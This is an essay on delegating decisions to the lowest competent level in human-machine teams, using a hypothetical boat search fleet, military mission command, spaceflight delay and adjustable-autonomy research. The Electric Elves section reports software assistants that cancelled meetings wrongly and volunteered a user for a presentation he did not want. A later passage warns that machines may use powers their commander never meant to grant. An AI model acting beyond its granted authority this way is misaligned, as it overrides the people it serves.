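# Subsidiarity in human-autonomy teams: delegating decisions to the lowest competent level

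## What subsidiarity means for a team of people and machines

Subsidiarity is the rule that a decision belongs to the lowest level of an organisation that is competent to make it, with higher levels stepping in only where lower ones cannot cope. Political theorists and lawyers mostly apply it to states, regions and towns, and the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 made it a principle of European Union law. The same rule can govern a human-autonomy team, which consists of at least one person and at least one autonomous machine working interdependently towards a shared goal. In such a team, the machine decides whatever it has the information, skill and permission to decide, and the people above it decide the rest. The main attraction is speed, since the machine can act without first reporting to those people and waiting for an order.

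In a hypothetical search for a life raft at sea, one supervisor ashore oversees twelve uncrewed boats. Each boat raises a decision every four minutes on average, such as what to do about a log dead ahead, a faint radar echo outside its own search strip, or lower fuel than planned. Together the boats raise three decisions a minute, or more than a thousand in a six-hour search. If all of them go to the supervisor, that person has an average of twenty seconds to understand a boat's situation, choose, and send the order. Subsidiarity is a way of sorting out which decisions the boats should settle and which should go to a person.

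The word "subsidiarity" is rare in writing on such teams. Officers and engineers describe much the same idea as delegation, decentralised execution or mission command. Robotics researchers write of adjustable autonomy, meaning that people can widen or narrow a machine's freedom to decide while it is working. The nearest technical use comes from systems engineering, where *Research and Education Towards Smart and Sustainable World* (2020) applies the term to hierarchies that keep central control but leave their subsystems relatively autonomous. It recommends them partly because they reduce the number of relationships between the parts.

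### Two origins

The best-known statement of the rule is in *Quadragesimo anno* (1931), an encyclical (a papal letter on doctrine) by Pius XI. Pius thought that the associations that once stood between the individual and the state had withered, and that the state was overwhelmed by the burdens it had taken over from them. He conceded that large associations must now do many things that small ones used to do, but he still called it "an injustice and at the same time a grave evil" to assign to a higher association what a lower one can do. He also argued that a state that leaves lesser matters to subordinate groups is freer to do what it alone can do, which he described as "directing, watching, urging, restraining". This argument from efficiency applies almost unchanged to the supervisor of twelve boats.

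Armies arrived at a similar rule separately. *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, an article from the Australian Army Research Centre, traces it to 16 December 1858, when Prussia's Prince Regent issued a cabinet order against premature intervention by superiors. The term, roughly "mission tactics", appeared in print only in the 1890s and refers to a method of leadership more than a tactic. The superior sets the purpose and the objective, and the subordinate decides how to achieve them. Its opponents, the "normal-tacticians", wanted binding standard procedures. They feared that an army could not bring mass and firepower to bear if it decentralised a complex attack. The same concern arises whenever a team that decides locally has to act all at once. The field manual of 1888 committed the army to independent action by subordinates, and the drill regulations of 1906 reaffirmed this after German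 officers had studied the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War.

Historians dispute how consistently the German army practised mission command. Boff, in *Don't Believe All Those Stories About The Germans And Mission Command*, regards it as a fiction at all but the lowest levels in the First World War. For the Second World War, Rickard (2022), in *The Full Will of the Commander*, argues that commanders kept more control over operations and subordinates than the usual account allows. Marco Sigg, whose German-language study runs from the wars of unification to 1945, found nearly the reverse of Boff's pattern. Independent action was scarce at the lower tactical levels, while senior officers used their freedom to go well beyond their orders. In three Second World War divisions, Sigg attributed this scarcity partly to better communications and partly to commanders who led from the front. German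 military writers had already asked between the wars whether radio removed the need for independence. The history therefore offers useful arguments for and against deciding locally, but little proof that doing so wins battles.

Several Western armies adopted a modified form of the idea, called mission command, in the late twentieth century. *Mission Command* (2020), a paper from Joint Staff J7, the training staff of the US armed forces, defines it as decentralised execution based on mission-type orders, where the commander's intent covers what to do and why, but not how. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and NATO as adherents, and assesses which principles of mission command a machine can meet. It concludes that a machine can meet the principles of risk acceptance and competence, but not mutual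 trust, because it cannot return a commander's confidence. For the other four principles (shared understanding, intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative), the paper's answer is "yes and no", depending on the context.

The two traditions disagree about who owns the decision. In Catholic teaching, a guild or local association has a right to the matters it can handle, and the state wrongs it by taking them away. In an army, superiors delegate authority and can withdraw it. The Prussian cabinet order did list an officer's "love and joy of service" among the things that meddling destroys, but the officer's freedom was always limited by the duty to obey the superior's intent.

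*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a paper on AI systems in government, separates these strands as allocation and self-determination. Allocation gives each problem to a tier with the capacity to handle it. If the higher tier is better at nearly everything, it can show in case after case that the lower tier lacks the capacity, and allocation alone gives no reason to stop tasks from moving upward. Self-determination does give a reason, because superior capability cannot override it.

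A boat has no right to self-determination, so the supervisor can take a decision back because of fog, because the boat's last three choices were poor, or for no stated reason, without wronging it. The case for leaving a decision with the boat therefore depends entirely on results, and it may no longer hold if the weather changes or the radio link improves.

### Superiors, subordinates and what passes between them

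In any delegation, the superior is the team member that hands over a decision and the subordinate is the one that receives it. Either may be a person, and the subordinate may also be a machine. The supervisor of the boats is their superior but is subordinate to the rescue coordinator who ordered the search. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (Hagos, El Alami and Rawat, 2024) requires that the machine govern itself to some degree in deciding and adapting, and distinguishes this from traditional automation, which follows pre-programmed rules. A boat that could only follow a fixed line of waypoints would be equipment, and there would be no decision to delegate to it.

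Intent is the superior's statement of the purpose and the desired end state, from which subordinates work out their own actions. For the boats, it might be "Find the raft before dark, and do not lose a boat to save an hour." Some armies also include the method, as in the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues quote, but a superior who fixes the method has less left to delegate.

Authority is permission to make a decision and act on it, and responsibility is the duty to answer for the outcome. A person can pass both, at least in part, to a human subordinate. When the subordinate is a machine, authority can pass to it, but responsibility stays with a person. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* describes this as delegating control to a machine while keeping command.

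The argument behind that formula is older. In *Re-conceptualizing Command and Control*, Pigeau and McCann (2002) defined control as the structures and processes that enable command and manage risk, such as standard procedures and rules of engagement. They defined command as the creative expression of human will needed to accomplish the mission. Their basic assumption was that only humans command, because only humans think flexibly enough for unexpected problems and only humans accept responsibility for success or failure. Norlander (2026), in *Cognitive Superiority*, keeps their conclusion and still describes creativity and anticipation as distinctly human. But the argument from creativity depends on what machines cannot do, so it weakens as machines improve. The argument from responsibility is stronger, because nobody can discipline a boat or put it on trial, however well it decides.

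### Three tests of the lowest competent level

A member of the team is competent to make a decision if it has the information the decision depends on, the skill to choose well from that information, and permission to decide. The lowest competent level is the lowest member that meets all three conditions. McDermott and Folds (2022) make a similar division in *Construal level theory in the design of informational systems*, where they write that human decisions in complex operations depend on the information people can reach, on their knowledge, skills and abilities, and on what their tools allow them to do.

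Most proposals concentrate on one or two of them. A 2017 essay from the US National Defense University Press relies on information. Under its "flexive command", a commander identifies where understanding of the situation is greatest at a given decision point and finds a way to connect it to the decision. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* separates skill from permission. Each autonomous system would carry a certified rating for each thing it can do, and commanders would set a temporary limit on autonomy for each part of the operating area. A system with the same skill rating in both places might engage a defined class of target on its own in an empty cell of the map but need direct human control in a cell that contains a hospital.

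In the case of the log, the boat's radar and camera hold the relevant information, while the supervisor's screen can show only an older and coarser copy. The boat has the skill if trials have shown it steering round objects in similar seas. It also has the supervisor's standing permission to avoid obstacles anywhere inside the search area. The boat then meets all three tests, so it decides how to avoid the log and need not tell the supervisor. If the only clear way round runs through a ferry lane that the boat may not enter, the boat still has the information and skill, but only the supervisor can give permission. The boat therefore holds off and passes the decision up, a step known as referral.

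The decision to abandon the search divides the tests among more members of the team. Each boat can measure its own fuel and the waves around it, but has no record of how thoroughly the other eleven have covered their strips. The supervisor has that record and so passes the information test. The skill needed is estimating whether anyone on the raft could still be alive and how far the raft has drifted, and software on one of the boats may do that better than a tired person. Only the rescue coordinator, who is above both the supervisor and the software, has permission to end the search. The coordinator is therefore the lowest member who can pass all three tests, but only after the supervisor has sent up the coverage record and the estimate.

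When a team member has the information needed for a decision but not the permission to make it, the team can send the information up to a superior who has permission, or the superior can give the subordinate permission. Sending the information up takes time. If the superior delegates the decision, they give up some control, and this is safe only if the subordinate has the skill to make it.

Permission differs from information and skill because a superior chooses whether to grant it. A supervisor who grants none becomes the lowest competent level for every decision, and so follows the rule without delegating anything. The rule constrains supervisors only if team members with the information and skill for a decision get permission by default, and the superior needs a reason to withhold it, such as the risk of an error that nobody could undo. Joint Staff J7 gives commanders similar advice about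 people, telling them to assess each new subordinate's strengths, experience and readiness to take the initiative, then match the degree of empowerment to what they find.

A machine can also have more permission than its supervisor meant to give it. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, warns that an autonomous system in the field may briefly use powers that its commander does not have, before any person has time to step in. For example, if a boat's software lets it cross the ferry lane, it can do so even if the supervisor didn't intend to allow it.

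### Levels of automation

Engineers have long had a simpler tool, a scale of how independently a machine acts. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known one in a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. In the wording now common, it has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything unaided. At level 2 the computer lists the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then reports to the person, at level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 it reports only if its program's criteria for reporting are met. At level 10 it acts without consulting or informing the person.

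The scale describes arrangements between a person and a machine, but it contains no rule for choosing among them. A boat may work at level 7 when it steers round a log and at level 4 when it recommends ending the search, so the boat has no single level. If salt spray blocks its camera, the boat is still at level 7 for obstacles, although it no longer has the information to avoid them. The scale also covers only two parties, while the search involves a coordinator above the supervisor and eleven other boats. The scale is more useful once the three tests have assigned a decision to a boat, because it can then be used to specify whether the supervisor gets a veto, a report or nothing.

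A high level of automation also does not mean that people are absent. *Losing the Loop*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, sets out a five-level military scale on which human judgement moves from the moment of action into system design and policy as autonomy rises. Even at Sheridan and Verplank's level 10, somebody has decided how a boat will treat a floating log, but they did so months earlier, at a desk, without seeing the log or the sea around it.

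## How deciding locally reduces delay

A boat that refers a decision to its supervisor senses an event, sends a report, and waits while the supervisor deals with earlier requests. The supervisor then decides and sends back an order, and the boat acts. A boat that decides for itself still has to sense, choose and act, but it skips the two transmissions and the wait. The information-transfer lag is the time from sensing the event until the supervisor's order takes effect, minus the time a local decision would have taken.

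At ten knots, a boat covers about 360 metres during that 70-second lag. If its radar picks up a log 200 metres ahead, the boat has to slow down or stop until the order comes. By then the log has drifted, and the order may no longer suit the conditions.

### What a report leaves out

Referring a decision to the supervisor also loses detail. The boat's cameras and radar record more than the link can carry, so the supervisor gets a summary, such as the log's size, bearing and distance. The summary may leave out a rope trailing from the log that could foul the propeller, because whoever designed the summary did not expect ropes to matter.

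The classic version of this argument comes from the economist Hayek (1945), who asked in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* how a society can use knowledge that no single person has in full. Much of this knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty. A central planner has to work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location, quality and other ways that may matter for the decision. Hayek concluded that the planner must somehow leave decisions that depend on local knowledge to the "man on the spot". The argument is strongest where conditions change quickly. Hayek conceded that drawing up a detailed plan centrally would be much less formidable if the plan could stand for years.

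Part of this argument weakens when the subordinate is a machine. A shipper cannot write down everything they know, but a boat's sensor record is already data, and a good enough link could carry all of it. The supervisor's attention would then be the limit, because someone with twenty seconds for each decision can make little use of twelve full video feeds. Hayek's point still holds fully when the people on the spot are astronauts. For *Leading Autonomous Component Teams in Multiteam Systems*, Bauer, Carter and Landon interviewed 31 current and former members of NASA's Mission Control about a future flight to Mars. One of them feared that with a long delay the controllers would lose the insight of a crew who "know what it looks and smells and feels like".

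Advocates of delegation sometimes forget Hayek's caveat that local knowledge alone is not enough to decide well. The person on the spot also needs some information about the wider system, which prices supply in a market. When tin becomes scarce, its users see a higher price and use less, without having to know whether a mine closed or a new industry opened. The boats have no prices, so they need a substitute, such as a short message that another boat has already searched the neighbouring strip.

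### The queue for the supervisor

The supervisor of the twelve boats receives an average of three requests for decisions a minute and can clear four. Although the supervisor is idle for a quarter of the time, requests still queue because they arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. The simplest standard model of this is the M/M/1 queue, which has one server and random arrivals. If requests arrive at an average rate λ and the server can clear them at an average rate μ, the average time from a request's arrival to its answer is 1/(μ − λ). For the twelve boats, that is 1/(4 − 3), or one minute. The radio link adds ten seconds for the two transmissions.

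| Boats | Decisions referred | Requests per minute | Average time to an answer | With the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | All | 3 | 60 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 15 | All | 3.75 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes 10 seconds |
| 16 | All | 4 | Never settles | Never settles |
| 12 | One-third | 1 | 20 seconds | 30 seconds |

Of the 70 seconds in the first row, the request spends 45 waiting behind other requests, and the supervisor spends 15 handling it. A perfect radio would therefore save at most 10 seconds. Letting the boats settle two-thirds of their decisions on board keeps those decisions out of the queue and cuts the average delay for the remaining third by 40 seconds.

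The table also shows how suddenly a workable arrangement can fail. Going from 12 boats to 15 raises the workload by a quarter but quadruples the time it takes to get an answer. With a sixteenth boat, requests arrive as fast as the supervisor can clear them, and the backlog has no stable average.

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. It also assumes that the supervisor never tires, that no boat abandons a request, and that the search lasts long enough for the average to settle, which takes hours when the supervisor is close to full capacity. Finally, it assumes that boats keep raising new decisions while they wait for answers to old ones. With fifteen boats, the formula implies an average of fifteen unanswered requests, one per boat. If boats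 stop while waiting, they send fewer new requests and the queue cannot grow without limit, but much of the fleet then drifts instead of searching.

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions, because a squall or a radio fault can hit every boat at once. Similarly, a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 hit nearly a third of the city and darkened traffic signals. Waymo's driverless taxis there are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may also request a remote check that its choice is safe. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three of them hindered emergency services, delaying an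 ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo also took longer to answer its hotline for first responders because of the surge in requests.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the event an "operational management failure" (Fortune, 2025). Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. After the blackout, it began sending the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, a remedy that fits Koopman's diagnosis. The company's account does not give the number of requests or the length of the waits, so we cannot tell from it how well the queueing formula would have predicted them.

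### When a quicker decision is worth more errors

If the boat chooses as well as the supervisor, it should decide, since referral only adds delay. The harder case is a boat that is quicker but makes more mistakes. Delegation then pays when

(local error rate − superior's error rate) × cost of an error < cost per second of delay × seconds saved.

Suppose the boat chooses wrongly in 8% of cases and the supervisor in 3%, and that each error loses 100 units and each second of delay loses 0.1. The boat's extra errors then lose 0.05 × 100, or 5 units per decision. If the boats refer every decision to the supervisor, making one locally saves 70 seconds, worth 7 units, so delegation is better. If they already settle two-thirds of their decisions on board, making another locally saves only 30 seconds, worth 3 units, which is too little to justify the extra errors. Whether to delegate a decision therefore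 depends on how many other decisions go to the supervisor, even when the boat and the decision stay the same.

Because of this dependence, boats that each decide separately whether to refer a decision will refer too many. Suppose that all three decisions a minute have the costs above, and that each boat applies the inequality to one decision at a time. The boats will keep referring decisions until the delay reaches 50 seconds, where the two sides are equal, which happens at 2.5 referrals a minute. Extra errors and delay then cost a total of 15 units a minute, the same as if the boats referred nothing. The total cost is lowest, at 12.6 units a minute, when the boats make about 1.55 referrals a minute. They exceed that rate because each boat ignores the delay its referral adds for the others. Somebody therefore has to set the amount of referral for the fleet as a whole. In practice decisions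 differ, and the supervisor's limited time should go to those where the boat's extra errors would cost most.

The inequality is reliable only if its inputs are accurate. The superior's error rate must be measured using the reports that actually arrive, which omit the ropes, and not the rate the same person would achieve on the boat. Both error rates have to come from trials. If the boat's goals differ from the supervisor's, it will also cause losses that a count of errors may miss. The result also depends heavily on how much is lost through each error. If a mistake causes a loss of 1,000 units and the error rates stay the same, the boat should refer the decision unless doing so takes more than 500 seconds.

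### Handing a decision over and taking it back

So far the boat could either decide alone or refer the decision and wait as long as it takes. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, showed what can go wrong when a machine has only those two options, and developed an alternative called a transfer-of-control strategy. It is a planned sequence of steps in which the machine can pass a decision to somebody, take it back if no answer comes, or change the team's schedule to gain time. For example, H(5)A means "ask the human, wait up to five minutes, then let the agent decide". This is similar to letting a machine act unless a person vetoes it in time. D stands for a change to the schedule, such as postponing a meeting by 15 minutes.

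Their model scores each strategy by its expected utility, using four ingredients. These are the quality of each party's decisions, the probability that a party will have answered by a given time, the cost to the team of waiting, and the cost and benefit of changing the schedule. For a strategy that asks a person first and takes the decision back at time T, the expected utility is

∫₀ᵀ p(t) [Q_H − W(t)] dt + [1 − F(T)] [Q_A − W(T)].

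Here p(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, and F(T) is the probability of an answer by time T. Q_H and Q_A are the qualities of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W is the accumulated loss from waiting. The first term covers cases when the person answers in time, and the second covers cases when the agent has to decide. If the person always answers after the same delay, and the only alternative is for the agent to decide at once, the comparison reduces to the inequality used for the boats.

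The agent should take a decision back once the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the benefit of having the person decide instead of the agent. If the loss grows at a steady rate and the chance of an answer in the next minute stays constant, that point may never come, so an agent that was right to ask is right to keep waiting, even if the total loss becomes large. Extending the time available for an answer helps most when the person is moderately likely to reply, because someone who almost never replies will leave the extra time unused and someone who replies quickly does not need it.

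The researchers developed the model after an embarrassing first attempt. Their system, Electric Elves, gave each member of a research group at the University of Southern California a software assistant called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user for presentations and ordered lunch. The first version learned from examples when to decide and when to ask. If it asked and got no answer, it waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone, but new failures followed. One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the limit expired. Another wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had over-generalised from its training examples. A third postponed a meeting almost fifty times, five minutes at a time. Tambe's assistant volunteered him for a presentation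 he did not want to give.

A single rule could not work because the users' availability varied too much. On average, they took about five minutes to answer a message at their desks and about an hour on a handheld device. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the model gave a utility of 14.8 if Friday decided alone, −277 if it asked and waited without limit, and 41.9 if it asked and later took the decision back. For a large meeting in which the user had a passive role and was away from the department, deciding alone and asking first both scored 14.6.

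The second version computed the best step for each of 2,800 possible states of a meeting. Ten people used the system between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of their meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of the delays without asking. It never repeated the earlier serious mistakes. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the developers were among the users and no comparable group worked without the system. In a broader test, which simulated randomly generated teams of 3 to 25 members, the best strategy transferred control more than once in 70% of cases. When delay did very little harm, though, the best strategy was usually to hand the decision to the most capable member and leave it there.

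Electric Elves avoided the boats' main difficulty because each Friday agent had its own user to ask. The model takes a person's response time as given, but the boats' supervisor answers more slowly the more they ask, so a fleet would have to recompute its strategies as the queue changed. The approach is still current. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) recommend transfer-of-control strategies for assistants built on language models, again using someone's calendar as the example. They warn that repeated requests for approval burden people, and that escalation is ineffective if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to decide.

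### Experiments with leaderless teams

Other studies compare whole organisations. In ELICIT, a computer game built for a US Department of Defense research programme, 17 players receive 68 clues about a fictional terrorist plot and must work out who will attack what, where and when. In the hierarchical version, a leader heads four teams, each handling one of the four questions and able to use only its own shared screen. In the "edge" version, nobody leads and everyone can use all four screens. The name refers to moving information and power to the edges of an organisation.

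Leweling and Nissen (2007), in *Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations*, ran 16 sessions with 68 people, mostly graduate students with military or government experience. They scored speed from 0 to 1, with higher scores for faster answers. Edge players averaged 0.47 and hierarchical players 0.33, a difference of about nine minutes in games that lasted up to 65. Their accuracy scores, 0.69 and 0.66, were not statistically significantly different.

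Edge players were faster than hierarchical players only when they could exchange "postcards" setting out their current theory of the plot, as two of the four groups could. With postcards, edge players scored 0.47 for speed and hierarchical players scored 0.25. Without postcards, hierarchical players also scored 0.47, and edge players were no faster. That second comparison is hard to interpret because the edge group consisted mainly of doctoral students in information science and the hierarchical group mainly of students with special-operations or intelligence backgrounds.

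The two groups that switched structure halfway through provide better evidence. The speed score rose from 0.16 to 0.40 in the group that moved from hierarchy to edge, and fell from 0.50 to 0.15 in the group that moved from edge to hierarchy. Even this comparison favors the edge teams, because the score averages all the players' answers, whereas a working hierarchy may need only its leader to reach the answer quickly. The main analysis also treats 210 answers as separate observations, although they came from only 16 sessions.

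Stanton, Walker and Sorensen, in *Phase Space Shifts in Command Structures in Networked Systems*, used records from seven sites to map who had communicated with whom in hierarchies and in edge teams, which had no formal leader. Both kinds of team formed star-like networks, in which information runs through a hub, and at five sites the edge teams were more star-like than the hierarchies. The researchers attribute this mainly to the task, which has a fixed answer and rewards bringing scattered facts together in one place. They suggest that an open-ended task that kept changing as the team worked might have produced different structures.

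ELICIT is therefore poor evidence about whether a boat should steer round a log by itself. The game's designers spread the clues so that no single player could solve the plot, so no individual passes the information test. A boat's own sensors provide most of the information it needs to steer round a log. The game is closer to the decision to abandon the search, which depends on records from all twelve boats. A hub is useful for that kind of decision, whether or not anyone has appointed it.

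### Delay in spaceflight

Adding a second supervisor can shorten a queue, but not the time a radio signal takes to reach Mars. In *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*, Parisi, Panontin and colleagues used records of faults on the Apollo missions and the International Space Station to examine which tasks would have to move from the ground to the crew as the delay grew. On the station, where there is almost no delay, more than 80 specialists on the ground monitor the systems and send most of the commands. On Apollo, with a round trip of about three seconds, the crew had to pilot the lunar module. The researchers estimate that at five to ten seconds, controllers can no longer reliably oversee the crew's work in real time. At one to five minutes, the crew has to make some urgent decisions alone, and at around ten minutes, it takes over all short-term control. There were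 no mission data for delays above three seconds, so those estimates come from replaying old incidents with an imagined delay.

Replaying Apollo 13 with a longer communication delay shows why a few seconds can matter. Controllers believed that a failing fuel cell had 18 minutes left. In that time the crew had to start up the lunar module and save navigation data, but the usual data-transfer procedure took about 20 minutes. The controllers shortened the procedure as they went and read the steps out, while three astronauts repeated them back and asked questions. A mission to the lunar surface may have a round-trip delay of up to 14 seconds. Thirty questions and answers at that delay would add seven minutes. A local decision therefore saves one round trip if a single order would have been enough, plus another for each question the superior would have had to ask.

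Robots on Mars have worked under a division of this kind for years. Caldwell, Nyre-Yu and Hill described it as it stood in 2019 in *Advances in Human-Automation Collaboration, Coordination and Dynamic Function Allocation*. A signal takes between 4 and 22 minutes each way, and a rover can exchange messages with Earth only a few times a day. Drivers on Earth therefore send waypoints and a desired end state, and the rover uses stereo images to avoid obstacles on the way. A large group of scientists on Earth chooses which targets to study, and engineers check that the rover can study them safely. The delegation inequality explains both parts of this division. The rover avoids rocks well enough on its own, and stopping for instructions at every obstacle would use up days. Choosing targets can wait for people on Earth, who are much better at recognising rocks of scientific interest, because the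 rocks will still be there the next day.

Experiments on human crews are less informative than these examples suggest. *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*, a review by Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, covers 22 papers on people working together across a delay, with 32 results. Of those results, 28 came from Mars-like delays of at least 30 seconds each way, and only one came from a delay in the lunar range. In that study, air traffic controllers working with drone pilots rated a five-second delay as less acceptable than a one-second delay, but the task had little in common with spaceflight. Four papers examined problem-solving under a Mars-like delay, all at five minutes each way rather than the maximum of 22. The review excluded two studies in which crews worked without help from mission control, so it leaves open how well a crew does when it decides alone.

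Practitioners' views are more consistent than the evidence. Nearly all of the 31 mission controllers in the study by Bauer and colleagues expected that crews would need more independence as delays grew longer. They disagreed about how to achieve this. About half wanted more onboard automation, while others distrusted it because thoroughly tested software had still gone wrong.

### When headquarters has the better picture

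A crew far from Earth may have to make urgent decisions even when people on the ground understand the problem better, because an answer from Earth could come too late to prevent damage. In 2013, a pump in one of the space station's two main cooling loops shut down, and the remaining loop could not provide all the cooling needed. In their replay of the incident, Parisi and colleagues describe how controllers restarted the pump from the ground while the astronauts carried on with their normal work. Engineers searched historical and manufacturing records that existed only on Earth. Fixing the problem took twelve days of continuous work by four shifts and finally a spacewalk to replace the pump module. On the way to Mars, with a delay of 20 minutes each way, four astronauts with less information and expertise than the ground teams would have to sort through about 30 alarms, restart the pump and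 decide which systems to shut down. The ground teams would still do the slower work of analysis and planning.

Networks can give headquarters a similar advantage on Earth. During the San Francisco blackout, a car at a junction could detect that one signal was dark, but only somebody with a view of the whole city could identify the cause as a regional power cut. The interwar German question of whether radio removes the need for independence is harder to dismiss when a fleet operator has live data from every vehicle.

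Faster decision-making at headquarters would also weaken the case for letting the boats decide. Most of their 70-second delay comes from the limits of one person's attention. If software ashore could answer every request within a second, with the same 3% error rate as the supervisor, the delay would fall to about 11 seconds. Deciding locally would then save 1.1 units through shorter delay but lose 5 through extra errors, so the boats should refer every decision for which the link is reliable. The remaining reasons to decide locally would be broken links, detail that the reports leave out, and events such as a wave that leave no time for even one round trip.

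When headquarters knows more, it can often share what it knows instead of making the decision itself. Waymo did this with its outage updates, and one such message can save many cars from sending the same query. The supervisor of the boats could broadcast a map every few minutes showing which strips the fleet has covered. A boat that picks up a faint echo outside its own strip could then check whether another boat has already searched there. It would have the information to decide whether to turn aside, without better sensors or software, if the supervisor has given it permission.

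## How a superior hands authority to a subordinate

Permission to "investigate echoes" is too vague for a boat to act on unless it also specifies how far outside its strip the boat may go, how much fuel it may use, and whether it must ask first. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, lists four things a delegation must contain: a task, some authority to decide how to carry it out, some resources, and some authority to decide how to use them. Miller's research firm, Smart Information Flow Technologies, has spent many years adapting the ways people delegate to one another for use with machines.

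A superior can hand over more authority by giving a boat a broader task, such as searching a whole strip instead of going to one waypoint, by letting it use more fuel, or by demanding fewer checks along the way. Miller proposes seven levels of authority for these checks. With full authority, the subordinate acts without telling anyone. At "inform" it must report what it does, and at "override" the superior can also step in and stop it. At "approval" it needs consent before it acts. At "recommend" it only proposes a plan, and the superior chooses the plan and who carries it out. At "monitor" it comments on the superior's own plan, and at "none" the superior delegates nothing.

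These levels resemble Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but Miller sets them separately for each task and each step within it. A boat investigating an echo might have full authority over its route, but have to inform the supervisor when it leaves its strip and get approval before dropping its only spare life raft. The engineer Tony Gillespie calls such a set of permissions the boat's authorised power.

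Both sides also have to mean the same thing by the name of a task. In *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (2007), Miller and Raja Parasuraman argue that delegation requires a shared hierarchical task model, which breaks each task into smaller ones. For the boats, "search a strip" might consist of travelling to the strip, following parallel tracks along it, checking echoes, and reporting the strip complete. The supervisor can then give an order at any level, and the boat works out the steps below it.

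### Five forms of order

Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, describes five forms that an order can take. A superior can use them singly or combine them.

| Form | An order to a boat | What the boat still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Find the raft." | Where to look, and how |
| Plan | "Sweep strip 4 from north to south in tracks 200 metres apart." | Its speed, and how to steer round obstacles |
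| Negative constraint | "Stay out of the ferry lane." | Any course that avoids the lane |
| Stipulation | "Whatever route you take, pass the lighthouse by 15:00." | The rest of the route |
| Policy | "An unfinished strip costs 40 points, and using reserve fuel costs 60." | Which loss to accept when it cannot avoid both |

A subordinate given a goal must achieve it by any means available, whereas one given a plan must follow it whatever the outcome. If the raft has drifted out of strip 4, a boat ordered to sweep that strip has done its duty once it has swept it, but a boat ordered to find the raft must still find it.

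A policy is useful when the superior has to give instructions long before anyone knows what will happen. Miller treats it as a set of rules, each with a value attached. The machine works out which rules each option would satisfy or break, adds up the values, and compares the totals. For example, a boat low on fuel could finish its strip using reserve fuel, for a penalty of 60 points, or turn back and leave the strip unfinished, for a penalty of 40. It would turn back, but if the supervisor raised the penalty for an unfinished strip to 80 because darkness was near, it would carry on.

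However, a policy ignores anything it gives no value. A boat that followed only those two rules would pass a capsized kayak without stopping. Miller's other four forms also require the subordinate to report back when it cannot comply. A policy never prompts such a report, because one option always scores best, even if every option is terrible. A supervisor who relies on a policy should therefore add a limit, such as "refer the decision if every option loses more than 100 points".

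Some evidence suggests that people, at least, act on priorities better than on prescribed actions. *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017) describes an experiment by Winner and colleagues in which some statements of commander's intent prescribed courses of action and others set priorities for choosing among them, such as how to weigh risk and cost. The statements that set priorities led to closer agreement about what the commander wanted and to better adaptation.

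### Playbook

A supervisor with twenty seconds for each decision has no time to write out goals, constraints and priorities. Playbook, an interface that Miller and colleagues developed, shortens the instructions by borrowing from sports, where a coach names a rehearsed move and the players carry it out. A play is a named task with a stored breakdown into smaller tasks. The supervisor chooses the play and fills in its parameters, and a planner works out the rest.

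Miller illustrates this with a prototype for planning missions by uncrewed combat aircraft. The operator first chooses from three plays. For one of them, "airfield denial", they must mark a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point on a map, and they can pick the aircraft or leave that to the planner. The stored breakdown already specifies that the aircraft must fly in, attack and leave, and that they may need to suppress air defences. When the operator presses "Finish Plan", the planner fills in the missing steps or reports that no plan is possible, for instance because the target is beyond the aircraft's fuel range. As few as five selections can produce a workable plan for several aircraft.

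An operator who wants more control can specify the details of any step, such as whether the aircraft fly in formation or spread out. In a "search strip" play for the boats, the supervisor might specify the corners of the strip, a deadline and the number of boats. The planner would choose which boats to send, their tracks and their speed, and the supervisor would intervene only if one of those choices mattered.

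A superior who calls a play leaves less for the subordinate to decide than one who only sets a goal. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, gives the example of the "Hail Mary" in American football, in which many players run far downfield and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The players can run in endlessly many patterns, but a running play does not count as a Hail Mary, even if it gains as much ground. The superior therefore knows roughly what will happen, which a goal alone does not guarantee. Miller also notes that calling a play is very quick, while giving detailed instructions takes longer. Reviewing the plan together takes longer still, but gives the superior a better understanding of what the subordinate will do.

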